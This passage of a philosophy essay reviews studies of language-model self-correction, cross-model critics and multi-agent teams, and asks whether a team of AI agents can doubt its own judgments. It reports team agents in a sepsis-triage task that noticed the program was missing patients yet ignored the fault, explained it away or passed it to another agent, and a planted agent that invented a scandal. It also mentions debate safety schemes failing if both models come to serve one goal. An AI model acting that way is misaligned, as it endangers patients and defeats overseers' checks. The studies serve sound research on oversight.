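Later experiments counted both changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on problems where a model must find true and false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

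On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same Claude model corrected 12.75% of its answers on a second look and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy therefore fell by only half a point, although about a quarter of its answers had switched between right and wrong. Gains tended to be larger on the problem types in that benchmark whose answers were easier to verify. A second look brought little or no gain on some tasks, including film recommendation, which has no clear test of success.

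In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a text, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Even when revision greatly improved accuracy, it introduced new errors. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong mathematics answers but spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to about 43%. If we treat the request to reconsider as a flag on every answer, r was 35% for the wrong answers and 81% for the right ones, so the assumption of a single r can be badly wrong.

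The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave eleven models the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions and tried five ways of asking for a revision. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and requests that pressed the model to switch made more additional answers wrong than they corrected.

In a comparison by Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, people improved their answers more than language models did under the same conditions. Human volunteers and models answered a question, then saw it again with their first answer and could change it. On multiple-choice mathematics, the average human score rose from 83% to 88%, while none of the five models' scores changed by more than about 1.5 points. When the task was to guess the star rating of a film review, the human error fell by 18% and every model's error grew. Most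 of these models are old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the models were just answering again. On the mathematics questions, revised answers were in most cases statistically no better than fresh ones. They attribute this to a lack of new information, because the model sees only the question and its own answer. This explanation cannot be complete, because the human volunteers improved without new information. It also doesn't fit Stav and colleagues' results on logical formulas, where the problem already contains everything needed to check an answer and the second look adds only the work of checking. Whether a second look helps seems to depend on whether it can do something the first did not.

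### Critics that are different models

A model may be worse at spotting its own errors than errors from elsewhere. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers from six models to questions about medical images and asked each model to judge all of them, without revealing which model had written which. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. This held even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's mistakes were to all the judges. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models that could correct an error from an outside source often failed to correct errors in their own output, with an average shortfall of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error prompted many of them to correct it, so they had the ability but did not use it on their own errors unprompted.

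Using another model as the critic avoids this bias but makes the critic's ability crucial. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge individual steps in difficult mathematical arguments. All three caught errors more easily in the work of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, than in that of the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, much like the undirected checker that Anthropic warns about. A weak model's input can also do harm. Reitich had small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing another small model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and got 10 wrong that it had previously got right.

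Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested critics on work more like that of a software team. A Claude model wrote 30 pieces of work, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then inserted five errors into each. The study ran 900 review sessions of ten kinds, some by the same model and some by models from OpenAI and Google. Two reviews by fresh copies of the Claude model together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

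The difference may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from a fresh perspective. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small remaining gap could easily be chance. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was equally independent of the author, scored no higher than the author's own model. The data also have a weakness, because Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the model's raw output.

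Song's results also bear on Anthropic's advice to have work checked by an agent that has not seen the conversation behind it. Reviewers received a single score combining how many errors they found with how many of their complaints were justified. Fresh copies scored 28.6% and reviewers in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. A second review in the original conversation scored lower than both, at 21.7%.

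Judging the evidence where critics disagree is a better way to combine them than taking a vote. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and debating agents tend to conform, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) lined up the agents' arguments, found the steps where they disagreed and had another model judge the evidence on each side. Average accuracy was about 3 points higher than with majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, the method recovered that answer in 65% of cases, while majority voting by definition recovered none. All the agents were small models, so the gain may differ for stronger ones.

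### Checks against tests and rules

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of criticism from its effect by using requirements that a program can check without error. They asked 19 models to write texts that met requirements such as a fixed number of words, certain words in certain positions or a maximum sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining breach, and the model had up to eight chances to revise.

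The program flags every faulty draft and no correct ones, so in the formula h is 1 and f is 0. The change in accuracy then simplifies to (1 − a)r and depends only on the reviser, which allows something close to uptake to be measured. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the weakest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in 17.4%. Some of that difference comes from the quality of the first drafts, so Jiang and colleagues also gave four small models identical drafts with the same precise feedback. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76% of the time and GLM-4 9B 13%.

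One Qwen model typically left the length of its text unchanged when the program asked it to add up to twenty words. Other models repeated drafts that the program had already rejected. In all these cases, the model had received correct criticism. The strongest current models, however, reliably act on clear, correct criticism of a text's form, and the remaining difficulty is getting the criticism right.

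Software tests can also be wrong, especially if a model wrote them. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem on which the first solution passed all the official tests, including the hidden ones, but failed a test that a model had generated from its own faulty reference solution. Two existing self-correction methods raised such false alarms on many problems. ExeCRE reduces them by estimating how reliable each reference solution is and ignoring tests from solutions that score below 0.95.

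### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Experimenters arranged every check described so far, but agents in a working team must often decide for themselves whether to check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, each with one project manager and eight programmers. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

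Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Team agents that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Those that didn't try ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent, often because the fault was outside the part they had been told to write. Controlling for testing, noticing and attempted repairs removed 84% of the single agents' advantage. This is a correlation,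 and the model that classified the transcripts knew how each run had ended, but the result fits what happened when the researchers changed the teams.

Adding critics did not reliably close the gap between teams of agents and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably close the gap either, although it helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most effective change was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole program and to make one programmer safety lead, with responsibility for the finished product and permission to change any file. Together, these measures brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

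The safety lead is much like Pettit's authorised subunit, which also needs a view of the whole and the authority to act on it. The reviewers examined one piece of work at a time and could only approve it or send it back. The document probably just made agents more cautious in their own parts, and it did not make them test or notice more.

The explanation is less well supported outside the sepsis task. When the teams built a program to recommend news articles, they again did worse than single agents at avoiding misinformation, by 3 to 17 points, and combining the document with a safety lead again helped most. But the Mythos team had the smallest gap on this task, and differences in testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models in the study came from Anthropic.

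### Agents that audit their own team

After a failure, a team can also ask which of its members caused it. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, let the agents themselves answer. Their hardest test involved a team of twelve agents modelled on a trading firm. In each session the researchers planted one fault, such as a news analyst that invented a corporate scandal. The agents voted on where the fault lay under several conditions. In one, each agent first wrote a report on its own conduct and that of its colleagues, and voted without seeing anyone else's report. In another, it read all the reports before voting. In a third, the agents could also question one another. For comparison, a single outside model read the whole session. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which each arrangement identified exactly the right culprit:

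| | Outside model | Own report only | All reports read | Reports and questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

Independent audits did far better than the outside model, but sharing the reports removed much or all of the gain. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from the future, and most reports mentioned it. Agents that read these reports usually kept the real culprit in their vote but added the analyst who had used the feed. Because nearly all of them added the same innocent analyst, it received at least as many votes as the culprit, and the team's verdict was wrong.

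The effect depends on the material. In a test with much shorter records, no condition did significantly better than another. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, reading the reports made little difference, but the questioning made the results worse. The method also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the final tally always included the correct number of culprits.

In the straw-vote procedure, the assessors need to know that the team's judgments conflict, but not which judgment their colleagues suspect. If each assessor writes down where it thinks the mistake lies before the discussion in step 6, the team gets the system-level feedback and keeps its members' opinions independent.

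### Kornblith's argument

In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have long expected too much of second-order thinking. Most of our beliefs form without reflection, and some come from unreliable processes such as prejudice or wishful thinking. A common remedy is to examine a belief and keep it only if it passes. Kornblith objects that the examination is another mental process that can go wrong. If we can't trust a belief until we have examined it, we can't trust the result of that examination until we have examined it too, and so on without end.

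We can stop the regress by trusting the examination because it is reliable, but then a reliable first-order process would deserve the same trust without any examination. So a judgment has no special authority because it is second-order. The reliability of our reflection is a question for psychology, and Kornblith thinks the answer is often discouraging. People who reflect on why they believe something frequently get the causes wrong and come up with reasons for what they already thought, which leaves them more confident but no more accurate.

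Much of the evidence on language models supports him. In Zhang's experiments, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases, and the models in *Verification Mirage* were most likely to accept their own errors. *ExeCRE* contains a small version of the regress. Its developers could not trust tests without checking them, so they added a check on the tests and stopped there by setting a reliability threshold. They did not need that check to have any authority beyond its track record.

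A defender of reflection can accept all this and still say that a fallible check is useful. Two unreliable processes can do better together than either alone if they tend to fail in different places. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons why this can happen even when the same model produces the answer and checks it. The checker can compare conflicting attempts, focus on a single claim, look up evidence for or against it, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. The gains that Stav and colleagues found on logical formulas support this defence, because checking such an answer differs from finding it and is easier. Kornblith need not disagree, since he denies only that reflection helps simply because it is reflection.

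The better reply starts from the release team's contradiction, which someone can find only by examining the team's judgments together. An assessor could become more reliable about security without discovering it. A check on the team's own judgments therefore addresses something that no first-order judgment about tests or security does. This makes the check useful but gives it no special authority. Kornblith could answer that the sequential priority rule keeps judgments consistent without anyone thinking about them. But that rule does not allow old judgments to be reopened, and a team that wants to reopen them must find out which one is at fault.

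"Aligning AI Teams" gives this reply some support. The danger to patients came from how the finished program behaved, and agents who attended only to their own part were unlikely to discover it. The trading team supports Kornblith's side again, because its agents examined the whole team's conduct and still went badly wrong once they had read each other's reports, which shows that a check can be unreliable even when it examines the right thing.

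### A reliable check need not be a second-order attitude

Whether a check is reliable doesn't determine whether it is a second-order attitude. The programs that Jiang and colleagues used never made a mistake, but they only counted words and compared the counts with a rule, and they would have done the same with a text from any source. A person who doubts her own opinions has a second-order attitude even if her doubts are usually misplaced. If unreliability disqualified a second-order attitude, Kornblith's complaint would make no sense, because it is about attitudes that people really have.

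Most of the experiments were designed to measure reliability, so they provide little evidence about whether a model judges a view as its own. In *Verification Mirage*, the judges had no information about who had written the answers, so a model that was lenient toward its own answer was not favouring it because it was its own. Whatever had caused the error probably also made the model accept it. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, some of the requests did refer to "your previous answer", so the resulting judgment was at least presented as a judgment about the model's own view. Experiments on introspection are needed to test whether a model has any knowledge of its own states beyond what such a label provides.

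Uptake matters to both questions, since a check that never changes anything neither improves accuracy nor looks much like doubt. But frequent change doesn't prove uptake. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns after a second look, and its score went down. A system that changes nearly every clue is responding to the request to reconsider, whatever it concludes about the clue.

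A better measure would compare how often a system changes judgments that a check flags as wrong with how often it changes judgments that the check approves. The larger the difference, the more the content of the verdict matters. The measure would also need Tao and colleagues' comparison with fresh answers, because a model may drop a wrong answer simply by trying again.

By this standard, the sepsis teams sometimes failed at the last step. An agent correctly judged that its team's program was missing patients, but the program stayed as it was. The trading team's audits could not have affected the session they concerned, because the agents did them only after it had ended. For such an audit to change the team's later judgments, its result would have to enter a record that the agents consult the next time they trade.

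## Whether the second-order judgment belongs to the group or to one of its members

Suppose a critic agent reads in the release team's record that the team has accepted q by two votes to one, and judges that the evidence does not support q. The critic knows that the team holds the claim it doubts, but the doubt may still be only the critic's, just as the post-room clerk's doubt about the company's accounts was only the clerk's. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would make such a doubt the group's own.

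### Szigeti's argument against group reasoning

Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, argues that only individuals reason, in roughly Pettit's sense of the word. His example is a university committee that may give a candidate tenure only for excellence in research, teaching and service. Each of its three members finds the candidate lacking in a different area, so the votes have the same pattern as the release team's. Collectivists, who regard some groups as agents in their own right, have drawn four claims from such cases:

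1. A group can be irrational.
2. It can be irrational even though its members are rational.
3. A group can act, as a group, to keep its attitudes rational, and can fail to.
4. A group can be responsible, as a group, for that failure.

Szigeti accepts that groups can be irrational when their members are not, and even that a group can believe something none of its members believes. But he denies that groups reason or bear responsibility of their own.

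To see why, suppose the release team's assessors are people. Assessor 1 learns that the team's judgments conflict, and she reconsiders her vote on q because she wants the team to be able to act. Szigeti calls her reason group-regarding, because it depends on her commitment to the team's aims. A self-regarding reason, such as wanting to get home early, depends on her private concerns. Both are reasons for her. People often feel torn between a duty to a group and a private obligation, and Szigeti thinks this would be hard to explain unless the same person felt the force of both. Once we know what each assessor did and why, we can explain the outcome without supposing that the group itself reasons.

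He also argues that the idea of a reason that belongs only to a group is incoherent:

1. Reasons guide action.
2. Only individuals act.
3. So reasons guide the actions of individuals.
4. So a reason for a group must also be a reason for some individual.

Even if no group reasons, a group can be irrational when its members are not. Szigeti's explanation is that each member has consistent opinions but has not considered how they will combine with everyone else's. A member may be blameless, since few people expect a majority vote to produce a contradiction. If she could have foreseen the contradiction and it harms someone, she is partly to blame. When a committee discovers its contradiction but cannot resolve it because nobody will change a vote, Szigeti would hold the members responsible, either equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were. He thinks blaming the committee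 would let them use it to avoid blame themselves.

The four-step argument works against the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's claim that a committee can have reasons that are not reasons for any individual. It doesn't show that groups have no reasons, because a group and its members can share a reason. A company's reason to recall a faulty heater is also its recall manager's reason to telephone the shops. Step 2 is also ambiguous. If it means that individuals carry out whatever a group does, Pettit agrees, but he takes this to be how groups act. If it means that groups never act, a collectivist has no reason to grant it. Szigeti's case therefore rests mainly on his claim that the members' own reasons explain everything.

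### An authorised voice

Pettit's account of how a group gets its attitudes starts from an idea of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The members of a group can appoint a spokesperson and agree to act on whatever the spokesperson declares to be the group's aims and beliefs. As long as the members go along with it, the declaration makes an opinion the group's, so the spokesperson cannot get the group's opinions wrong as a reporter could. Pettit points out that few groups have a single spokesperson, and that the discursive dilemma prevents majority voting from filling that role. Members can instead construct a voice for the group through the straw-vote procedure or an authorised subunit.

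On this view, a doubt belongs to the group if it comes from a part of the group whose findings the other members have agreed to act on. Nobody has agreed to act on the clerk's doubts about the accounts. If the audit committee shares those doubts, the company withdraws the accounts, and even a director who privately trusts the accounts must stop relying on them in the company's name. The critic in design A is like the clerk, even if it has read the whole record, because the author agent may ignore its comment. The reviewer in design C is more like the audit committee, because when it reopens q, the assessors have to vote again whether or not they share its doubt.

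Szigeti can accept every fact in this description. Each director has a group-regarding reason to respect the audit committee, and Szigeti denies only that their agreement creates a further reasoner. But a list of individual opinions would leave out the agreement, which explains why the committee's doubt changes the company's conduct and the clerk's does not. If Szigeti includes the agreement in his description of the individuals, he has also described the company's organisation. The remaining disagreement is then partly about whether to call what that organisation does "reasoning".

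Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that a group does not really intend anything if, as Pettit holds, it is always up to each member whether to act for the group. Intending to do something settles the question of whether to do it. If someone decided on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, but treated the question as open again on Saturday morning although nothing had changed, we would doubt that she had ever intended to go. Similarly, a group has not settled what it will do if its members can always decide not to act for it. One might reply that if one member refuses, another will step in. Roth answers that someone must then find the replacement, which raises the same problem again.

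A software team can avoid this regress more easily than a committee can. If an assessor agent fails to vote, an ordinary program can start another copy and give it the same task. The program has no interests of its own and does not decide each time whether to serve the team. But the less discretion the members have, the more the team resembles a beehive, which Pettit still considers an agent, though a different kind from a human group.

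### Who does the authorising?

If a group reasons only after its members have authorised a voice, something must authorise that voice before the group exists as an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, calls this a bootstrapping puzzle. In his opening example, a television station asks three viewers about its schedule. Most want Olympic diving to replace one of two programmes, but most also want to keep the first programme, and most want to keep the second. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, so no single agent holds all three preferences and nobody is irrational. Inconsistent majority votes are irrational only if they belong to one agent. So it seems the release team must already be an agent before its contradiction can be a fault in its thinking.

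Pettit answers that the members can share a purpose before they form an agent. Each intends that they achieve the purpose together, intends to do her part, and does so because she believes the others intend the same, and all of this is common knowledge. Each then has her own reason to remove contradictions that would get in the way. Townsend accepts that this could explain why the members feel pressure to make the group consistent, but doubts that it explains how they respond. To reason as a group, he thinks, they would have to become parts of the group's machinery, and nobody can intend to do that as an agent. He compares it with wanting to discover a partner's affair by accident, which one can hope for but cannot set out to do, because the discovery would no longer be an accident.

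The comparison is unconvincing. A violinist who agrees to follow the conductor's tempo still plays every note intentionally, even if she would have chosen a different tempo. Pettit likewise thinks members act intentionally when they do what a group requires, even if they do so unwillingly and for lack of a better job. If an assessor can decide to vote in the way that keeps the team consistent, she is still acting for herself in the sense needed to make that decision.

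Townsend tentatively suggests that other people help to make a group an agent by treating it as one. Some philosophers think that people become trustworthy partly because others trust them, and a company might likewise learn to keep its statements consistent because its customers hold it to them. Being treated as an agent may well affect how a group develops, but outsiders can treat a group this way even when nothing inside it makes it an agent. For example, a customer could hold design A to its security verdicts, but the critic's comments would still be optional.

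For AI teams, the puzzle about origins has a simple solution, because an engineer can set up the record and give the reviewer its powers before any agent starts work. Szigeti, however, argues that when an administrator chooses a committee's voting procedure, the administrator's action keeps the committee rational, not any action of the group. This fairly describes a procedure that needs no further judgment, such as the sequential priority rule, but it fits design C less well. There, the engineer has given the reviewer authority to find contradictions but may never have heard of q, and the doubt about q arises only when the reviewer reads the record. Similarly, people did not choose most of their own capacity for reasoning, yet we do not credit their doubts to their parents or teachers.

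### Members that may not reason

Szigeti writes about human groups, and his alternative to group reasoning requires members who can reason. Some AI agents may be able to do this. If a reviewer agent can weigh reasons, its instruction to keep the team's judgments consistent gives it something like a group-regarding reason. It may have no self-regarding reasons to weigh against this one, since an agent that runs only for the length of a task does little outside the team. Whether Szigeti's account applies to a team of AI agents therefore depends on what its members are like.

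Members can have attitudes when the group has none. Suppose a researcher compares three agents by asking each the same question about security and counting the answers. Each agent may doubt that the change is secure, but they don't form a team that could share the doubt, just as there was no single viewer behind the television station's majorities. Design A is less extreme because its agents do form a team, but the critic may be the only agent that ever has the doubt.

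A group might also have judgments when none of its members does. If the three assessors were replaced with simple programs, one that counts failed tests, one that scans for known security flaws and one that checks for a backup, none of them would have an opinion about the release. The team as a whole might still have judgments if it keeps a record, updates it in response to evidence and acts on it. Pettit treats living things similarly, as networks of cells that can have attitudes although no cell does. Roth makes a similar point about functionalism, on which the rationality of the whole need not depend on that of the parts. Szigeti explains group irrationality by members' failure to consider how their judgments will combine. That explanation does not apply here, because a security scanner is incapable of considering how its output will combine with a backup checker's, so any reasoning about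 the team's judgments would have to be done by the team as a whole.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, supports the view that nothing in such a team does. His argument concerns moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
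3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models lack both capacities.
5. So language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

If a model cannot take any output as its own, a critic agent cannot hold a view as its own and doubt it, or accept an obligation to its team. Keshet compares a person who sees a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. To the person, her thought is about the dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. The reading is about the temperature only to people who use the thermometer, which can malfunction but cannot make a mistake.

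Keshet groups language models with the thermometer for several reasons. They learn statistical patterns in text without the experience of the world that could connect words to things. They draw each word at random from a set of probabilities, which does not amount to choosing it. A reasoning model may compare several answers, but it selects one by its likelihood, its agreement with the others or some external score, without recognising any of them as supported by reasons. A model may also write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, and it cannot reconcile the two.

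The last point is weaker for a team than for a single model, because a team with a record and a reviewer can find two conflicting statements and withdraw one, as design C does. Keshet could answer that the record still means something only to its human readers, but his reply to functionalism does not establish that. He argues that matching a person's inputs and outputs is not enough for meaning, but functionalists also require the right relations among internal states. His account of training also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that score well. Models are therefore shaped by more than predicting human text, though this does not show that they have commitments, since developers usually choose the scoring.

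If a contradiction in a human committee's judgments causes harm, Szigeti assigns responsibility to any members who should have changed their votes. If Keshet is right, an AI team has no such members, and the responsibility lies with the people and institutions that designed, deployed or used the team.

### One model as author and critic

Suppose a single model both writes the software change and criticises it, under different instructions. If each model counts as one agent, the critic is examining its own work. Szigeti could then accept its doubt as self-doubt, because an individual is doing the reasoning. If the critic is instead another company's model that makes the same comment, the doubt becomes one member's opinion of another's work, although the team handles the comment exactly as before.

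It is more plausible to count each running copy of a model, with its own conversation, as a separate member. Two copies have the same training and are prone to the same mistakes, but neither can access the other's conclusions until someone passes them on. When the critic copy finds the case for security weak, the author copy goes on treating q as settled until it receives the critic's comment. The critic's doubt therefore does not become the author's or the team's merely because the copies run the same model.

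A single copy can also play both roles in one conversation. It writes a draft, is instructed to look for faults, and then criticizes and revises the draft, which is still in its input. No other member is involved, so if there is any doubt about the draft, it belongs to this copy. It is still unclear whether the copy has attitudes at all, and whether it treats the draft as its own view or as text it has to improve.

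Many systems fall between these arrangements, with one model that plans the work, settles every disagreement and uses the other agents only to carry out its instructions. Pettit remarks that we might see a group under a dictator simply as one individual who has gained extra power through the others' cooperation. Such a team could doubt its own judgments without being a group agent, because the doubts would be the planner's.

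### Replacing the critic

In another case, the team stays the same but its reviewer changes. On Monday the reviewer in design C finds that the evidence for q is weak and marks q as doubtful in the record. The team's procedures forbid other agents from building on a doubtful judgment until the assessors have voted again. That night, before the vote, the engineers replace the reviewer with a different company's model but leave the record and procedures unchanged.

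On Tuesday morning, with the old reviewer gone, the other agents still decline to build on q, and the assessors still have a vote to hold. Both would be true even if the engineers had not yet installed a new reviewer, in which case no current member would ever have examined the evidence for q. If the doubt had belonged only to the old reviewer, it should have disappeared with that reviewer. On a functionalist view, the fact that it has the same effects as before is good evidence that the team holds it.

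Szigeti need not object to this. He grants that a group can have a belief that no member has, as long as having it does not require the group to reason. The team's belief that its evidence for q is weak seems to meet that condition, since the old reviewer did the reasoning and the team only retained the result. If so, a group could have second-order beliefs even if Szigeti is right that groups never reason their way to them. An intention to reconsider q is harder for him to allow, because it commits the team to acting on its own judgments.

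A stored doubt is also not enough for a group to have a mind about something. Pettit requires that the group have a settled way of updating its attitudes that survives changes in its members. The new reviewer may be so lenient that it clears q without looking closely, or so strict that it reopens half the record. In either case, the old standards of evidence belonged to the old reviewer. Engineers could test this by giving both models the same records, containing known contradictions and unsupported claims. If written procedures lead both to reopen mostly the same judgments, the disposition to doubt belongs to the team's organisation as well as to whichever model is reviewing. Models differ so much as critics that a replacement might not pass this test.

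### A test for collective goals

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond) offers a formal test of whether a group acts as one agent. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts its behavior, including how it behaves when someone changes its circumstances. The test does not consider what goes on in the members' minds.

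The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model contains the individual agents, their choices and how each responds to changes in the others' behaviour. The coarse model replaces some or all of them with one agent. One rule, τ, translates the values in the detailed model into coarse ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The coarse model is accurate if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

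P_detailed(τ(V) after y) = P_coarse(V* after ω(y))

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the coarse one. In words, changing the real system and then simplifying the result gives the same probabilities as simplifying the system first and making the corresponding change there. The single agent must also choose what best serves its goal in every situation, and its choices must vary with the situation. Without this last requirement anything would pass, because a stone can count as serving a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.

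The main example is the actor-critic method, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims only to predict accurately. An actor aims only to choose the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7, and otherwise the system ends up in state 0. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.1. The critic predicts a reward of

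- 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for action 0;
- 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for action 1.

The actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices as the pair in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every such change, so the pair pursues a goal that neither part has.

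They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country chose its pollution level by a voting method and responded to the others' choices. The researchers weakened citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax might, and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new levels. For comparison, they measured the error from assuming that nothing would change. The errors, added up over the five countries, were:

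| How each country decides | Treating countries as agents | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Dictator picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries with random dictators were unpredictable because a different citizen's preferences could decide each time. If each country had one permanent dictator, the single-agent model would fit perfectly, since in this simulation a country's preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's. The test therefore does not distinguish a group's goal from the goal of a member who controls the group.

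The test also does not detect second-order attitudes. An actor-critic pair passes it, although the critic in this method shares only a name with a critic agent. It predicts what an action will bring, which is a first-order judgment about the world, and never examines a judgment of the whole system. The coarse model leaves the critic out. Two release teams that behaved alike under every intervention would get the same result even if one constantly re-examined its own judgments and the other never needed to. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) has a similar limit. It uses information theory to measure how far a group of language-model agents works as an integrated whole, but a well-integrated group need not have any view of itself.

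A critic can be less effective if it and the model it criticizes act as one agent. Some AI safety proposals have two models debate so that each exposes the other's errors, but this fails if both come to serve one goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their framework could help rule this out. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group is at most trivially an agent if its decision-making components never adjust their policies to changes elsewhere in the system. They have not yet applied the framework to teams of language models.

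Engineers could adapt the test to look for second-order attitudes by intervening on the team's judgments. They might insert an unsupported judgment into the release team's record and, on another occasion, show the team the same judgment in a different team's record. A team that monitors its own views should reopen the judgment in its own record and at most remark on the other team's mistake. There would be evidence of a second-order desire if the team's behaviour were better explained by a desire for its record to be well supported than by a desire only for safe releases. A fixed script could respond correctly to the one fault its programmer had foreseen, so the engineers would also have to vary the fault and block the usual repair.

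## Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires and whether a group can be more than a wanton

In design C, a reviewer agent can doubt one of the release team's judgments. Similarly, a person can want one of her desires to stop influencing what she does. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that this ability separates persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices. He called an agent that lacks it a wanton. Philosophers have since asked whether a government or a company can care which of its goals prevails, or whether it only pursues whichever is strongest. The same question arises for a team of AI agents.

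### Three addicts

For Frankfurt, an agent's will is the first-order desire that actually moves it to act. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. In an example of Frankfurt's, described in Pomona College's course notes on his essay, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but he does not want to take the drug. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

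Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally strong. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him.

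| | Takes the drug | Attitude to the craving | Acts of his own free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | yes | wants it not to move him | no |
| Willing addict | yes | wants it to move him | yes |
| Wanton addict | yes | none | no |

The willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would move him even if he hated it. Frankfurt still holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him.

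The wanton may also have conflicting desires, such as wanting the drug and wanting to stay sober for a job interview. He can act on only one of them, but he has no preference about which, so the outcome is neither a victory nor a defeat for him. The unwilling addict wants one desire to prevail, so he is defeated if the other does.

### How clever a wanton can be

Frankfurt counts all non-human animals, young children and some adults as wantons. Wantons need not be stupid or impulsive. The wanton addict might spend weeks working out how to get the drug cheaply, comparing dealers and saving money. He reasons about how to satisfy his desires but never about whether he wants to act on them.

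AI agents are often built with the same division of labour. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes how people can give an AI system an end goal and some constraints and let it find the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the taxi does the rest, including making split-second decisions to avoid accidents. If we credit the taxi with the goal of reaching the station, it may reason very well about traffic while having no attitude towards that goal.

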